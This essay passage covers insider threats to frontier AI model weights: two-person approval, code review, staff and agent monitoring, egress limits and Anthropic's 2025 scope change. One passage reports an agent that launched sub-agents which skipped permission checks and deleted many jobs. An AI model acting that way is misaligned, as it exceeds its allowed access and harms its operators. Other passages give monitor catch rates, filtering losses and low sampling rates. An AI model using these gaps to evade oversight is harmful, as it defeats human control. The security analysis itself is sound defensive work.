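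Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the headcount. Anthropic redacts some details of its controls for public safety, but a rounded figure such as "fewer than 50" would help an attacker very little, because someone trying to recruit an insider needs names and can already find job titles online. Outsiders could use the figure to see whether access grows with the company and to check any argument that insiders with access are too few to include in a weight-protection claim. A developer that considers the number too sensitive to publish could show it to an outside auditor, with the definition and the list of exceptions, and publish the auditor's conclusion.

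## Requiring a second person's approval

Some employees need to reach the weights, however much a developer restricts access. Multi-party authorization requires them to get another person's approval first. This supports the premise that one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to reach the weights. The strength of that support depends on how carefully people review requests and on what the requester can do after approval.

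### Origins in nuclear security and software

The best-known form of the rule protects nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, its purpose is to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that crews in American missile silos have to turn two keys at nearly the same time, and that the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

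The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires at least two people from the department's personnel assurance program, each of whom understands the task and can detect an incorrect or unauthorized step. US Air Force doctrine lists the two-person concept as one of several safeguards, alongside personnel monitoring and coded locks.

Computer security borrowed the idea, but in most computer systems the second person approves a request and goes back to their own work, rather than watching the operation as they would in nuclear work. The US standards agency NIST includes such a rule in its catalogue of security controls, under the name dual authorization. NIST recommends it as a way to reduce insider risk, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*.

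In *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues compare requiring a second person's approval to code review, in which one programmer's change needs another's approval before it takes effect. They expect it to catch honest mistakes and to deter employees from abusing their access, since they would risk their jobs. An outside attacker has to compromise a second person or disguise the request well enough to pass review. The approvals also leave a record for later investigations.

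*Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 blog post by Anthropic, argued that AI developers needed the same rule. It cited bank vaults that open only with two people's keys, and review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It recommended that nobody have persistent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needs access would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and thought even small AI companies could manage it, though Anthropic was still implementing the rule at the time.

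OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system. Researchers need approval from several parties to reach storage that holds model weights, and their access lapses unless they renew it. In May 2025, Anthropic described two-party authorization for weights as a best practice that other security-conscious organizations had already established.

### How Anthropic's two-party control works

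According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity, and give a justification. A second party must then authorize the access at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period.

The security key stops a thief who has only a password. The justification gives the approver a reason to assess and investigators a record to check later. Because approval comes at the time of the request, the approver considers a particular need instead of permanently admitting someone to a trusted group. Access then expires, so the employee has to ask again. Anthropic adds that the system helps its monitoring because there is less access to watch.

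The report does not specify who may act as the second party, how long permission lasts or how often approvers refuse. It also describes two-party control only for access to weights, a narrower use than the 2023 post recommended.

OpenAI said in 2024 that its AccessManager service sends each access request to approvers chosen under a policy for that resource, which can be strict or flexible. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, but humans made the decisions. The insider threat entry in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists screening, training, monitoring and restricted execution, but not a second person's approval.

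RAND proposed a stricter rule for copying the full weights, the most dangerous action. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, would have to approve each instance of copying and the number of copies. Security staff would have to review other sensitive actions beforehand, even if that caused a significant delay.

Two-party control supports the premise that no one person can gain access to the weights alone. The stronger premise, that no one person can copy the weights alone, also needs limits on what people can do once they have access. If an engineer has a genuine reason to load the weights and a colleague correctly approves the request, the engineer could still use that access to steal the weights without the colleague's help.

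### Review of code changes

A developer also needs a second person to review code changes, because an engineer who can edit the relevant code may be able to bypass the request system or weaken the approval check.

At SL3, RAND wants at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting an existing flaw. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and adopting it, so that several people have a chance to see and block it. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled two employees' devices could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

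In May 2025, Anthropic reported new rules for code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews. Every change must carry a cryptographic signature, which makes it hard for one engineer to submit code under another's name. Specific teams own the critical parts of the code. Anthropic presents these measures as a defense against supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software the company relies on, but the measures also constrain its own engineers. Partners that host its models must also have multi-party code review.

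Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up the re-review of small updates to changes that people have already approved. This saves time, but a small update after approval gives an insider a good opportunity to hide a harmful change. If human reviewers come to rely on Claude's opinion, the rule will be closer to requiring one person and a model than two people. Anthropic says Claude adds to the review and does not replace the reviewer.

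A reviewer can stop a harmful change only if they recognize it as harmful. NIST's rule for system changes, quoted in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two people with the skill to judge whether a change is correct, and makes both accountable for it. Even experts can miss a well-disguised attack. RAND's list of past attacks includes a backdoor, discovered in 2024, that the maintainer of a common open-source Linux utility had not noticed.

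### What makes an approval meaningful

Barrett and colleagues consider an approval system of little value if the technology or the social situation prevents approvers from refusing. An engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk. Google's engineers suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit all or some approvals of a certain type. The pressure to approve may well be greater at an AI developer when an expensive training run has stopped and the person asking for access is trying to restart it.

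The approver also has to understand what they are approving. A request to "load this version of the model on the test cluster and return its scores" is much easier to judge than one for "access to the weights storage for eight hours", which could cover almost anything. A tool can also limit the requester to the narrower task. Barrett and colleagues recommend narrow requests for these reasons. At Google, employees can link a request to a specific bug report or customer case, so that software can check that the work exists and matches the data they want. This makes it harder to invent a reason for access, but it doesn't stop an employee from abusing access that their real work requires.

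An approver who understands a request may not be independent of the person making it. A teammate knows whether the request makes sense but may also be a friend, or may soon need a favor in return. Someone from another department has less reason to be lenient but is less likely to understand the request. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar tension in choosing who audits past actions. They prefer team members for reviewing emergency access, because a colleague can notice when someone repeatedly opens a resource they don't need.

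Approvers need to be technically independent too. If everyone uses the same type of company-managed computer, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several and approve their own request. For very risky operations, Google makes the requester confirm on a separate, hardened phone. This protects against hacked workstations but, as Barrett and colleagues point out, does nothing by itself against a dishonest employee. Such an employee can confirm their own request, so a second person's approval is still necessary.

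An administrator who can edit the list of approvers, create accounts or turn off the check can bypass the second approval alone. The developer therefore has to require a second person's approval for changes to the approval system too. The NIST text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* recommends that staff who administer access controls not also administer the audit functions. With that separation, an administrator could still bypass the check but couldn't erase the evidence.

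Finally, the developer has to limit what happens after approval. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer making an emergency repair through a closely monitored gateway computer. The computer may have no internet access, and a peer may have to approve each command. This arrangement is much closer to the nuclear rule, because the second person stays involved during the work. It would be far too slow for everyday research, but a developer could reserve it for rare operations such as copying the full weights. For other work, the developer has to rely on restricted interfaces and caps on outgoing data.

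### How much a second approval could reduce the risk

The example of 200 people with access, each with a 0.1 percent chance of attempting a theft in a given year, can be extended to include approvals. As before, the figures are invented. Suppose now that every attempt succeeds unless an approver stops it. The possible outcomes in a year are:

- Nobody attempts a theft: 0.999^200 ≈ 81.86 percent.
- Exactly one person does: 200 × 0.001 × 0.999^199 ≈ 16.39 percent.
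- Two or more people do: 100 − 81.86 − 16.39 ≈ 1.75 percent.

If no second approval is required, a theft occurs in either of the last two cases, so the yearly chance of theft is about 18 percent. If a theft needs two willing people, it occurs only in the last case, and the chance falls to about 1.75 percent, roughly a tenth as much.

That figure assumes that approvers never approve a thief's request by mistake. If they wrongly approve a lone insider's request 30 percent of the time, the risk rises by 0.30 × 16.39 ≈ 4.92 percentage points, to 1.75 + 4.92 ≈ 6.7 percent. Most of the remaining risk then comes from mistaken approvals rather than conspiracies.

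| Lone insider's request wrongly approved | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.75% |
| 10% of the time | 3.4% |
| 30% of the time | 6.7% |
| 60% of the time | 11.6% |
| 90% of the time | 16.5% |

To halve the original risk, approvers would have to stop about 55 percent of lone attempts. This may be difficult when the thief is an engineer whose job involves loading the weights, because a dishonest request can look exactly like an honest one. If approvers accept 90 percent of these dishonest requests, the rule will do little to stop these engineers. It could still work well against an employee with no plausible reason to ask.

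The error rate also depends on whether a refused insider can ask someone else. If so, three tries at 30 percent each give a 66 percent chance of approval (1 − 0.7^3), and the yearly chance of theft rises to 12.5 percent. A developer can prevent this by showing earlier refusals to the next approver or by sending them to the security team.

The calculation leaves out the difficulty of finding a willing accomplice. Asking the wrong colleague could end the plot. Suppose the 200 people work in 20 teams of ten and only a teammate can approve a request. The chance that at least one team contains two willing people in a given year is about 0.09 percent. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states the general assumption behind such rules, that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone.

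But people also influence one another. Teammates may share a grievance, a friend may agree to help, and an outside recruiter can approach two employees. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, since an insider then can't count on a particular accomplice being on duty. In the earlier version of the example, where a crisis makes many people more likely to act in the same year, the chance of two or more attempts rises to 3.4 percent. With a 30 percent error rate, however, the total rises only from 6.7 to about 7.0 percent, so a developer with careless approvers would gain more by improving its approvals than by guarding against collusion.

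### Why approval becomes routine

Almost all the requests that approvers see are honest. If each of the 200 people makes two requests a week, they make about 20,800 a year. The example has an average of 0.2 attempted thefts a year. If each thief makes one request, roughly one request in 100,000 comes from a thief. An employee who handles an equal share of the approvals would see a thief's request about once every thousand years. Someone who has approved hundreds of requests without a problem will probably stop reading them closely.

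Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become a formality and emergency access can become routine unless the company's culture supports careful review. Ordinary helpfulness can also weaken controls, as it did when an intern at Google swiped Linwei Ding's badge for him.

Neither Anthropic's May 2025 report nor OpenAI's 2024 post gives approvers' error rate, so the 30 percent in the example could be far too high or too low. A developer could measure its own rate by having testers submit requests that approvers should reject. If approvers rejected all of 60 such requests, the true error rate would probably be below 5 percent, as long as the test requests were as convincing as a real thief's. RAND recommends a similar drill at SL3, in which security staff stage attacks to see whether employees report them.

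### Exceptions and the NSA's experience

Even the two-person rule for nuclear weapons allows exceptions. According to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, staff may break the rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. Companies have similar reasons for exceptions, since the only engineer awake when a service fails at night may need to act alone. Google calls this kind of emergency access "breakglass", and its teams may review each use at a weekly meeting. OpenAI wrote that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, with other controls to compensate.

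Emergency access routes give a thief another way to reach the weights. RAND notes that systems with multi-party authorization commonly have such a route, and that companies often secure alternative routes less well than the main one. It also describes attackers who deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting the victim to bypass its own defenses in the rush to restore the service. An insider who knows how to cause an outage could create an emergency in the same way.

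The US National Security Agency (NSA) had strong reason to get two-person rules right after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked its surveillance files, but it still struggled. ExecutiveGov's *DoD Inspector General NSA Lacks Detailed Strategy to Implement Secure the Net* (2017) reports that the Defense Department's inspector general credited the agency with four of seven security measures, including two-person access controls at data centers and machine rooms. However, the inspector general's August 2016 report, available from the National Security Archive, found that the NSA had not identified specific actions to make approvers follow consistent processes when they granted privileged access. According to Sophos, the NSA's own inspector general found that, as of March 2018, the agency still hadn't properly implemented two-person controls at data centers and equipment rooms.

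These audits are better evidence of how organizations implement two-person rules than of how well approvers judge requests, because the published findings don't count wrongly approved requests. But they show that an organization can get credit for having a two-person rule despite serious gaps in how it works.

A few exemptions can undo much of the benefit. Suppose approvers in the 200-person example never make mistakes, but 20 people can reach the weights without a second person's approval. The yearly chance of theft roughly doubles, from 1.75 to 3.4 percent. In May 2025, Anthropic was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It did not say whether any of these exceptions or bypasses allowed an employee to reach the weights without a second person's approval.

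## Monitoring staff and limiting data flow

An engineer with a good reason to load the weights can pass every access check and still try to steal a copy. Monitoring records what staff do so that the security team can spot a theft, and egress limits cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Together, these controls support the premise that the developer would detect and stop a theft before the thief had a full copy.

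### From log entry to response

Monitoring begins with ordinary records of which account asked for the weights, which program read the files, how much it read and where the data went next. Each system keeps its own log, so a developer sends copies to a central store where software can compare them. With Linwei Ding's badge records and his laptop's network address in one place, a simple rule could have raised an alert the same day.

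By May 2025, Anthropic was logging security events centrally and analyzing them automatically, with alerts for suspicious activity. Its two-party control also helps with detection, because a read of the weights that matches no approved request is suspicious. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it monitored actions on its servers and employees' devices, using systems aimed at malicious insiders as well as outside attackers.

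Some alerts come from fixed rules and others from anomaly detection, in which software learns what is normal for a person or team and flags departures from it. Reading a terabyte in a day would stand out for a researcher who usually reads a few gigabytes of test results, but not for an engineer who loads whole models every morning. Anomaly detection is therefore weakest against the people with the most access, unless the theft requires a step that their job doesn't, such as sending data to a new address. A patient thief can also increase their activity slowly enough that the software treats it as normal.

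Decoys, or honeypots, avoid much of this difficulty. The security team plants something that nobody has a reason to touch, such as a file that looks like the weights of an unreleased model, and investigates any attempt to open it. Honest staff rarely trigger these alerts, though a curious engineer occasionally might. In May 2025, Anthropic listed honeypots among its measures but did not say what they imitate. Decoys work best against intruders and employees who explore beyond their own work. They are less effective against someone who loads the real weights every day, because that person has no need to search for them.

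After an alert, an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new assignment or a planned move of data. It is better to do this before questioning the employee, who might destroy evidence. If the analyst finds no explanation, the team can suspend the account, lock the laptop and preserve the logs before interviewing the employee. Google questioned Ding first, and he still had his laptop weeks later to delete files from it.

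Software can respond to a suspected theft without waiting for an analyst. Anthropic wrote that its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Blocking a transfer does an honest engineer little harm because someone can restart it. An accusation is much harder to take back, so it makes sense to automate only reversible responses and leave the rest to people.

### How much time an egress limit buys

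Because model weights are large, an egress limit makes them slow to steal. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, copying them out takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

The extra time helps only if someone notices the transfer before it ends. In the table below, the security team has a fixed chance each day of noticing a transfer in progress, either 10 percent or 1 percent. Both figures are invented.

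| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Copy finishes unnoticed (10% a day) | Copy finishes unnoticed (1% a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 89% | 99% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 30% | 89% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 0.0005% | 31% |

Slowing the transfer from 10 megabytes to 100 kilobytes a second makes success almost impossible when detection is good, but the thief still succeeds almost a third of the time when it is poor. If nobody is watching, even a slow transfer always finishes. Ding uploaded files for about 19 months before Google stopped him, which is long enough to take 5 terabytes at 100 kilobytes a second.

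A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. Engineers routinely store each number in a model less precisely to make the model cheaper to run, though this usually reduces its quality somewhat. Sending a version a quarter of the size would take 29 days at 100 kilobytes a second. If the daily chance of detection is 1 percent, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 31 percent with the full-size weights to 75 percent with the smaller version.

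The developer can't set the limit below the rate it needs to serve its customers. Suppose a cluster of machines serving customers sends out a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 4 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in less than three days. The developer can't cap this cluster at 100 kilobytes a second without cutting off most of its customers, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights among the answers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such a check should make it harder to hide data among the answers, although Anthropic described its aim more generally as ensuring the integrity of the model's output.

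A developer that offers its model through other companies' clouds has to send the full weights there, so it needs an approved route that carries terabytes. An insider who can use or redirect that route can avoid the cap on network traffic. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of a data center. Anthropic added a roadmap goal for the physical security of data centers in October 2026 because it was building more of its own.

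An egress limit is useful largely because it doesn't require anyone to judge an employee's character. It slows an honest researcher, a thief, a hacker with a stolen password and an AI agent equally. The staff who administer the limit are the exception, because they can raise it, approve a new destination or turn off the alarm. The developer therefore has to guard these settings as carefully as the approval system.

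### Anthropic's limits since May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other main security measures. It expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't yet. Setting the limits had already improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to isolated networks, if that became necessary.

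By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary" and put egress limits first in a list of ten notable controls on weights. It wrote that the limits made a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". This is a much more modest claim than the goal it had set in 2025, since even slowing a theft from two hours to two days would make it more time-consuming.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, listed ten controls, including egress limits. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness.

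The clearest sign of progress is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. By then, the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security push that began in April and temporarily included about 150 product engineers. The block lets data go only to approved destinations, so a thief has to get a new destination approved or misuse an existing one. It works well with a speed cap, which slows transfers to any destination.

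None of Anthropic's accounts from May 2025, February 2026 or August 31, 2026 gives the data rate its limit allows or how long the company would need to notice a theft. Without those two numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a thief would have to stay hidden for hours or for months. Publishing the exact limit might help a thief plan, but the company would give away much less by publishing the result of a test in which staff tried to move a dummy file the size of the weights past the controls.

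### Why most alarms are false

If thieves are rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about almost everyone it flags. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its detector catches 99 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff. These figures are invented and optimistic. The detector will almost certainly flag the thief, but also about 30 of the 2,999 honest employees. The chance that any particular flagged person is the thief is 0.99 / (0.99 + 29.99), or about 3 percent.

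If the company repeats the check every month and one thief appears every five years, investigators will clear about 1,800 false alarms for each thief. For even half of the people flagged in a single check to be guilty, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,000 honest employees.

| How the company uses the detector | False alarms per check | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
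|---|---|---|
| On all 3,000 employees | 30 | 3% |
| Only on the 200 who can reach the weights, including the thief | 2 | 33% |
| On all 3,000, with an alert only if a second, independent detector agrees | 0.3 | 77% |

Limiting access makes monitoring more accurate because there are fewer honest people to flag by mistake. Combining signals helps even more, but only if they are independent, which they often aren't. For example, an engineer who joins an urgent new project may work odd hours, open unfamiliar files and move a lot of data, all for the same innocent reason.

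Frequent false alarms also make reviewers careless. Anthropic has seen this in its oversight of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Employees are often asked to check an agent's commands before they run. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly all the commands they saw were harmless. In August, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer.

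### What tests of detectors have measured

Researchers have few real thieves to test detectors on, and companies rarely share their logs, so most tests use artificial data. Many academic studies use a dataset from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It simulates the logins, emails and file copying of a fictional company's staff, with scripted malicious employees added. In one popular version, 70 of 1,000 employees are malicious. The detector from the example above would catch about 69 of them and raise about nine false alarms, so 88 percent of the people it flagged would be malicious, compared with 3 percent at the company with one thief. A high score on such a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a real company would face.

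Anthropic has published detailed results on a related problem, monitoring AI agents that work inside the company. In February 2026, it had a model check at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that agents made for more than 90 percent of its employees. In tests on simulated attacks, this monitor caught 91 percent of 187 subtle attacks and nearly all of those in two smaller sets. It also caught all five attacks that researchers had written into records of real sessions. That is encouraging, but five attacks are too few to rule out a true catch rate as low as 60 percent.

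Those scores cover only the first stage of the process. The monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week, far too many for people to read. A second model removed likely false alarms, another tool summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not yet tested the second model's filtering.

Results for a later version, published in August, show why the omission mattered. According to Zvi, filtering reduced false alarms about 185-fold but also discarded many real attacks, including most of those in two of the tests. If a filter did the same for the company with 3,000 employees, the 30 false alarms would fall to fewer than one, but the chance of catching the thief could fall from 99 percent to below 50 percent. A developer that quotes only its first-stage detection rate may greatly overstate its chance of catching a thief.

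According to Zvi's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the monitoring process and found several new vulnerabilities. Zvi says that Anthropic has since fixed some of them and that none was as severe as those it already knew about. That is poor reassurance, since it means the worst known weaknesses were ones the company had already found and not fully removed.

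All of this evidence is about software agents, which leave complete written records of what they do. A human thief can plan in their head, talk to an accomplice in person and photograph a screen, so detection rates for staff are probably lower. Neither the May 2025 nor the February 2026 account of Anthropic's security includes a detection rate for staff.

### The "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic plans to monitor much more. Its roadmap sets a goal of moving toward an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical development activities and have AI search them for security threats, concerning behavior by human and AI insiders, and signs that someone had manipulated a model's training. In the roadmap's October 2026 update, Anthropic reported progress on several other goals but not on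 this one.

The case for this goal is strongest where monitoring has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made an innocent mistake but has no record to confirm this. Someone copying weights would not have left such obvious damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

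AI could make complete logging more useful by reading the records. Google's logs took in trillions of data points a day, more than any human team can read. A model could compare an employee's requests over several months with their assigned work and detect a pattern in which each step looks harmless. Anthropic caught several attacks in its customers' traffic only by looking across many requests over time.

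Coverage also has to be unpredictable. In mid-2026, Anthropic's agent monitoring sampled some types of traffic at 0.2 percent and others at 0.02 percent, and it skipped any step in which an agent used no tools. If someone takes 100 suspicious actions, the chance that the monitor samples at least one is about 18 percent at the higher rate and 2 percent at the lower. Zvi argues that a developer should randomly sample every category, however safe it seems. The same applies to monitoring employees, because an insider who learns which systems nobody checks will use those.

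Staff are well placed to learn how their employer monitors them. Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap, partly to keep details of its defenses from attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. Telling staff how they are monitored is fair and probably deters some thefts. But because they can read the full plans, the redactions protect the company much more from outsiders than from its own staff.

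The AI that reads the records also needs oversight. It would have access to more information about the company than almost any employee, and it would have to report misconduct by other AI models, perhaps including copies of itself. An insider who could change its instructions could tell it to ignore a particular person.

### Privacy, trust and whistleblowing

Complete records of AI development would also contain much about the people doing it. An employee's messages and requests to AI agents can reveal that the employee is struggling, looking for another job or at odds with a manager. Monitoring only the agents doesn't avoid the problem, because their logs include employees' requests.

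Privacy already conflicts with complete monitoring. In February 2026, a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of its agent monitoring. Some of them worked with users' data, which needed privacy protections that the monitor could not yet provide. Protecting that data left a gap in monitoring where an insider would have faced less scrutiny.

Monitoring can also damage the trust that research depends on. People may stop looking at other teams' work or asking unusual questions if they expect an investigator to ask why. Resentment could also make theft more likely. If heavy monitoring raised each employee's chance of attempting a theft by half, it would have to stop a third of all attempts just to keep successful thefts from increasing. But investigators with good logs can clear an innocent person quickly, and employees who handle something very dangerous may accept scrutiny that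 would be unreasonable in most jobs. This justification for scrutiny is much stronger for the few people who can reach the weights than for the whole staff.

The most serious harm from monitoring may be to whistleblowers. An employee collecting evidence that their company is hiding a danger may open files outside their own project, save copies and contact outsiders, just as a thief would. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Such promises are hard to keep if the company records everything on its systems. Anthropic's published description of the "eyes on everything" goal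 does not address staff privacy or whistleblowing.

Some safeguards could reduce the conflict between monitoring staff and protecting whistleblowers. The developer could limit monitoring to systems that hold or control the weights, hide employees' names until two people approve revealing one, and record every search of the logs. It could also let an outside organization run the reporting channel, so that a report never passes through company systems. But most of these safeguards depend on the same managers whom a whistleblower might want to report, and records collected to catch thieves could later be used to find the source of a leak. An outside auditor with access to the record of searches would make the developer's promises to follow these safeguards more credible.

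Egress limits raise few of these problems, because the evidence a whistleblower needs is tiny compared with the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a whistleblower could send out 10 megabytes of documents in under two minutes. A developer that wants to protect only its weights can therefore rely heavily on egress limits and closely monitor only a small group of staff. A developer that also wants to protect its code and research ideas can't, because those files are as small as the whistleblower's documents, so it will be under more pressure to monitor everyone.

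## Anthropic's May 2025 exclusion of insiders with weight access

Employees who need the weights for their work are the hardest insiders to stop. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed these employees from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard. It released Claude Opus 4 on May 22 and announced the same day that it had put the standard into effect (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). On May 23, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published objections to Anthropic's reasons for the change and to its timing.

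### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2025

In version 1.0 of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic did not list insiders as in or out of scope. It promised that at ASL-3, non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". It counted hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers, and left out about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

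Anthropic addressed employees separately by committing to specific controls. Staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and would know that the company monitored their activity. The insider threat program would require multi-party controls, and a dedicated team would test for insider threats.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, replaced most of these specific controls with a requirement to be highly protected against a list of attackers that included "internal employees". In a footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" but not the risk from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.1 (2025) kept this wording.

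Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept "internal employees" on the list but changed the footnote. Anthropic now promised robust controls only against "basic" insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

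| Version | In force from | Insiders covered | Insiders excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Not stated, but the policy included specific controls on staff | None named |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | "Most insider risk" | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Insiders who have such access or can request it, and all state-compromised insiders |

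The earlier footnote excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised. The new one excluded insiders who met either condition, and it used "sophisticated" in a much broader sense.

Version 2.2 probably changed less for state-compromised insiders than it appears to. In the main text of versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic had already excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company, and gave "insider compromise" as an example of their methods. An unskilled employee working for a foreign government therefore seemed to be covered by the footnote but excluded by the main text. Version 2.2 removed that contradiction. It made a larger change for employees with weight access who act for themselves, a criminal group or another company.

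The 2024 rewrite had made this kind of edit more important. Under version 1.0, Anthropic committed to specific controls on engineers with weight access, regardless of who was in scope. Under version 2.0, it committed instead to protecting weights against the attackers in scope, and described its plans for particular controls, such as multi-party authorization, as non-binding. Version 2.2 then took these engineers out of scope without restoring the commitment to specific controls. Anthropic still expected the standard to involve minimizing and monitoring access to weights, and its lower ASL-2 standard still called for an insider risk program, but it no longer had to show that these measures would stop such an engineer.

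On its website, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The edit was short, but the executive summary still described the standard as protection against theft of the weights by "non-state attackers", as it had in version 2.1. An engineer who sells the weights for money is a non-state attacker in the ordinary sense. Someone who read only the summary, or only the list of groups in scope, would probably have concluded that the standard covered that engineer.

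### Who falls outside the standard

The word "sophisticated" usually suggests skill, but Anthropic's definition depends entirely on access. A few hypothetical employees show the effect.

| Employee | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hacker without weight access, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Junior engineer who can request weight access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
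| The same engineer, bribed by a criminal group | Covered | Engineer excluded, criminal group covered |
| Office manager without weight access, coerced by a foreign government | Unclear | Excluded |
| Expert engineer recruited by a foreign government | Excluded | Excluded |

The entries for the earlier versions assume that "most insider risk" includes ordinary cases like these. The newer wording leaves the case of the bribed engineer unclear. Organized cybercrime groups are in scope, but Anthropic did not specify whether that includes a theft in which the group pays someone who is out of scope.

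The size of the excluded group depends on who can request access to the weights. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 20 have standing access and another 180 can request it. The standard then excludes 200 people. If a manager lets 400 more engineers request access, the standard excludes 600 people, even though the policy hasn't changed. The standard is now easier to meet because it no longer covers theft by those 400 engineers, although the risk of theft has risen because three times as many people have access or can request it.

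Read literally, the definition of a sophisticated insider could cover every employee. It requires only that an employee "can request" access, even if approval is unlikely. If every employee can make a request, no "internal employees" remain in scope. Anthropic presumably did not intend this, but it did not say who may file a request.

Greenblatt was concerned that the phrase "systems that process model weights" was undefined. He first guessed that it includes any way of working with the weights except through a restricted interface that the company has strong reason to trust. On that reading, the exclusion could cover a large share of technical staff.

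The policy also doesn't define "insider", which later caused a dispute about people outside Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, replied briefly that the May 2025 update addressed the concern, which would be true only if some employees of cloud companies count as insiders.

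Another Anthropic employee defended a similar reading, in which an insider is anyone with authorized access, but acknowledged that it might be unusual and offered to push for clearer wording. Habryka estimated that this reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had assumed that 50 to 100 were excluded. Neither figure comes from Anthropic's records, but such different estimates from careful readers are good evidence that the definition was unclear.

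### Weapons misuse and the comparison with jailbreaks

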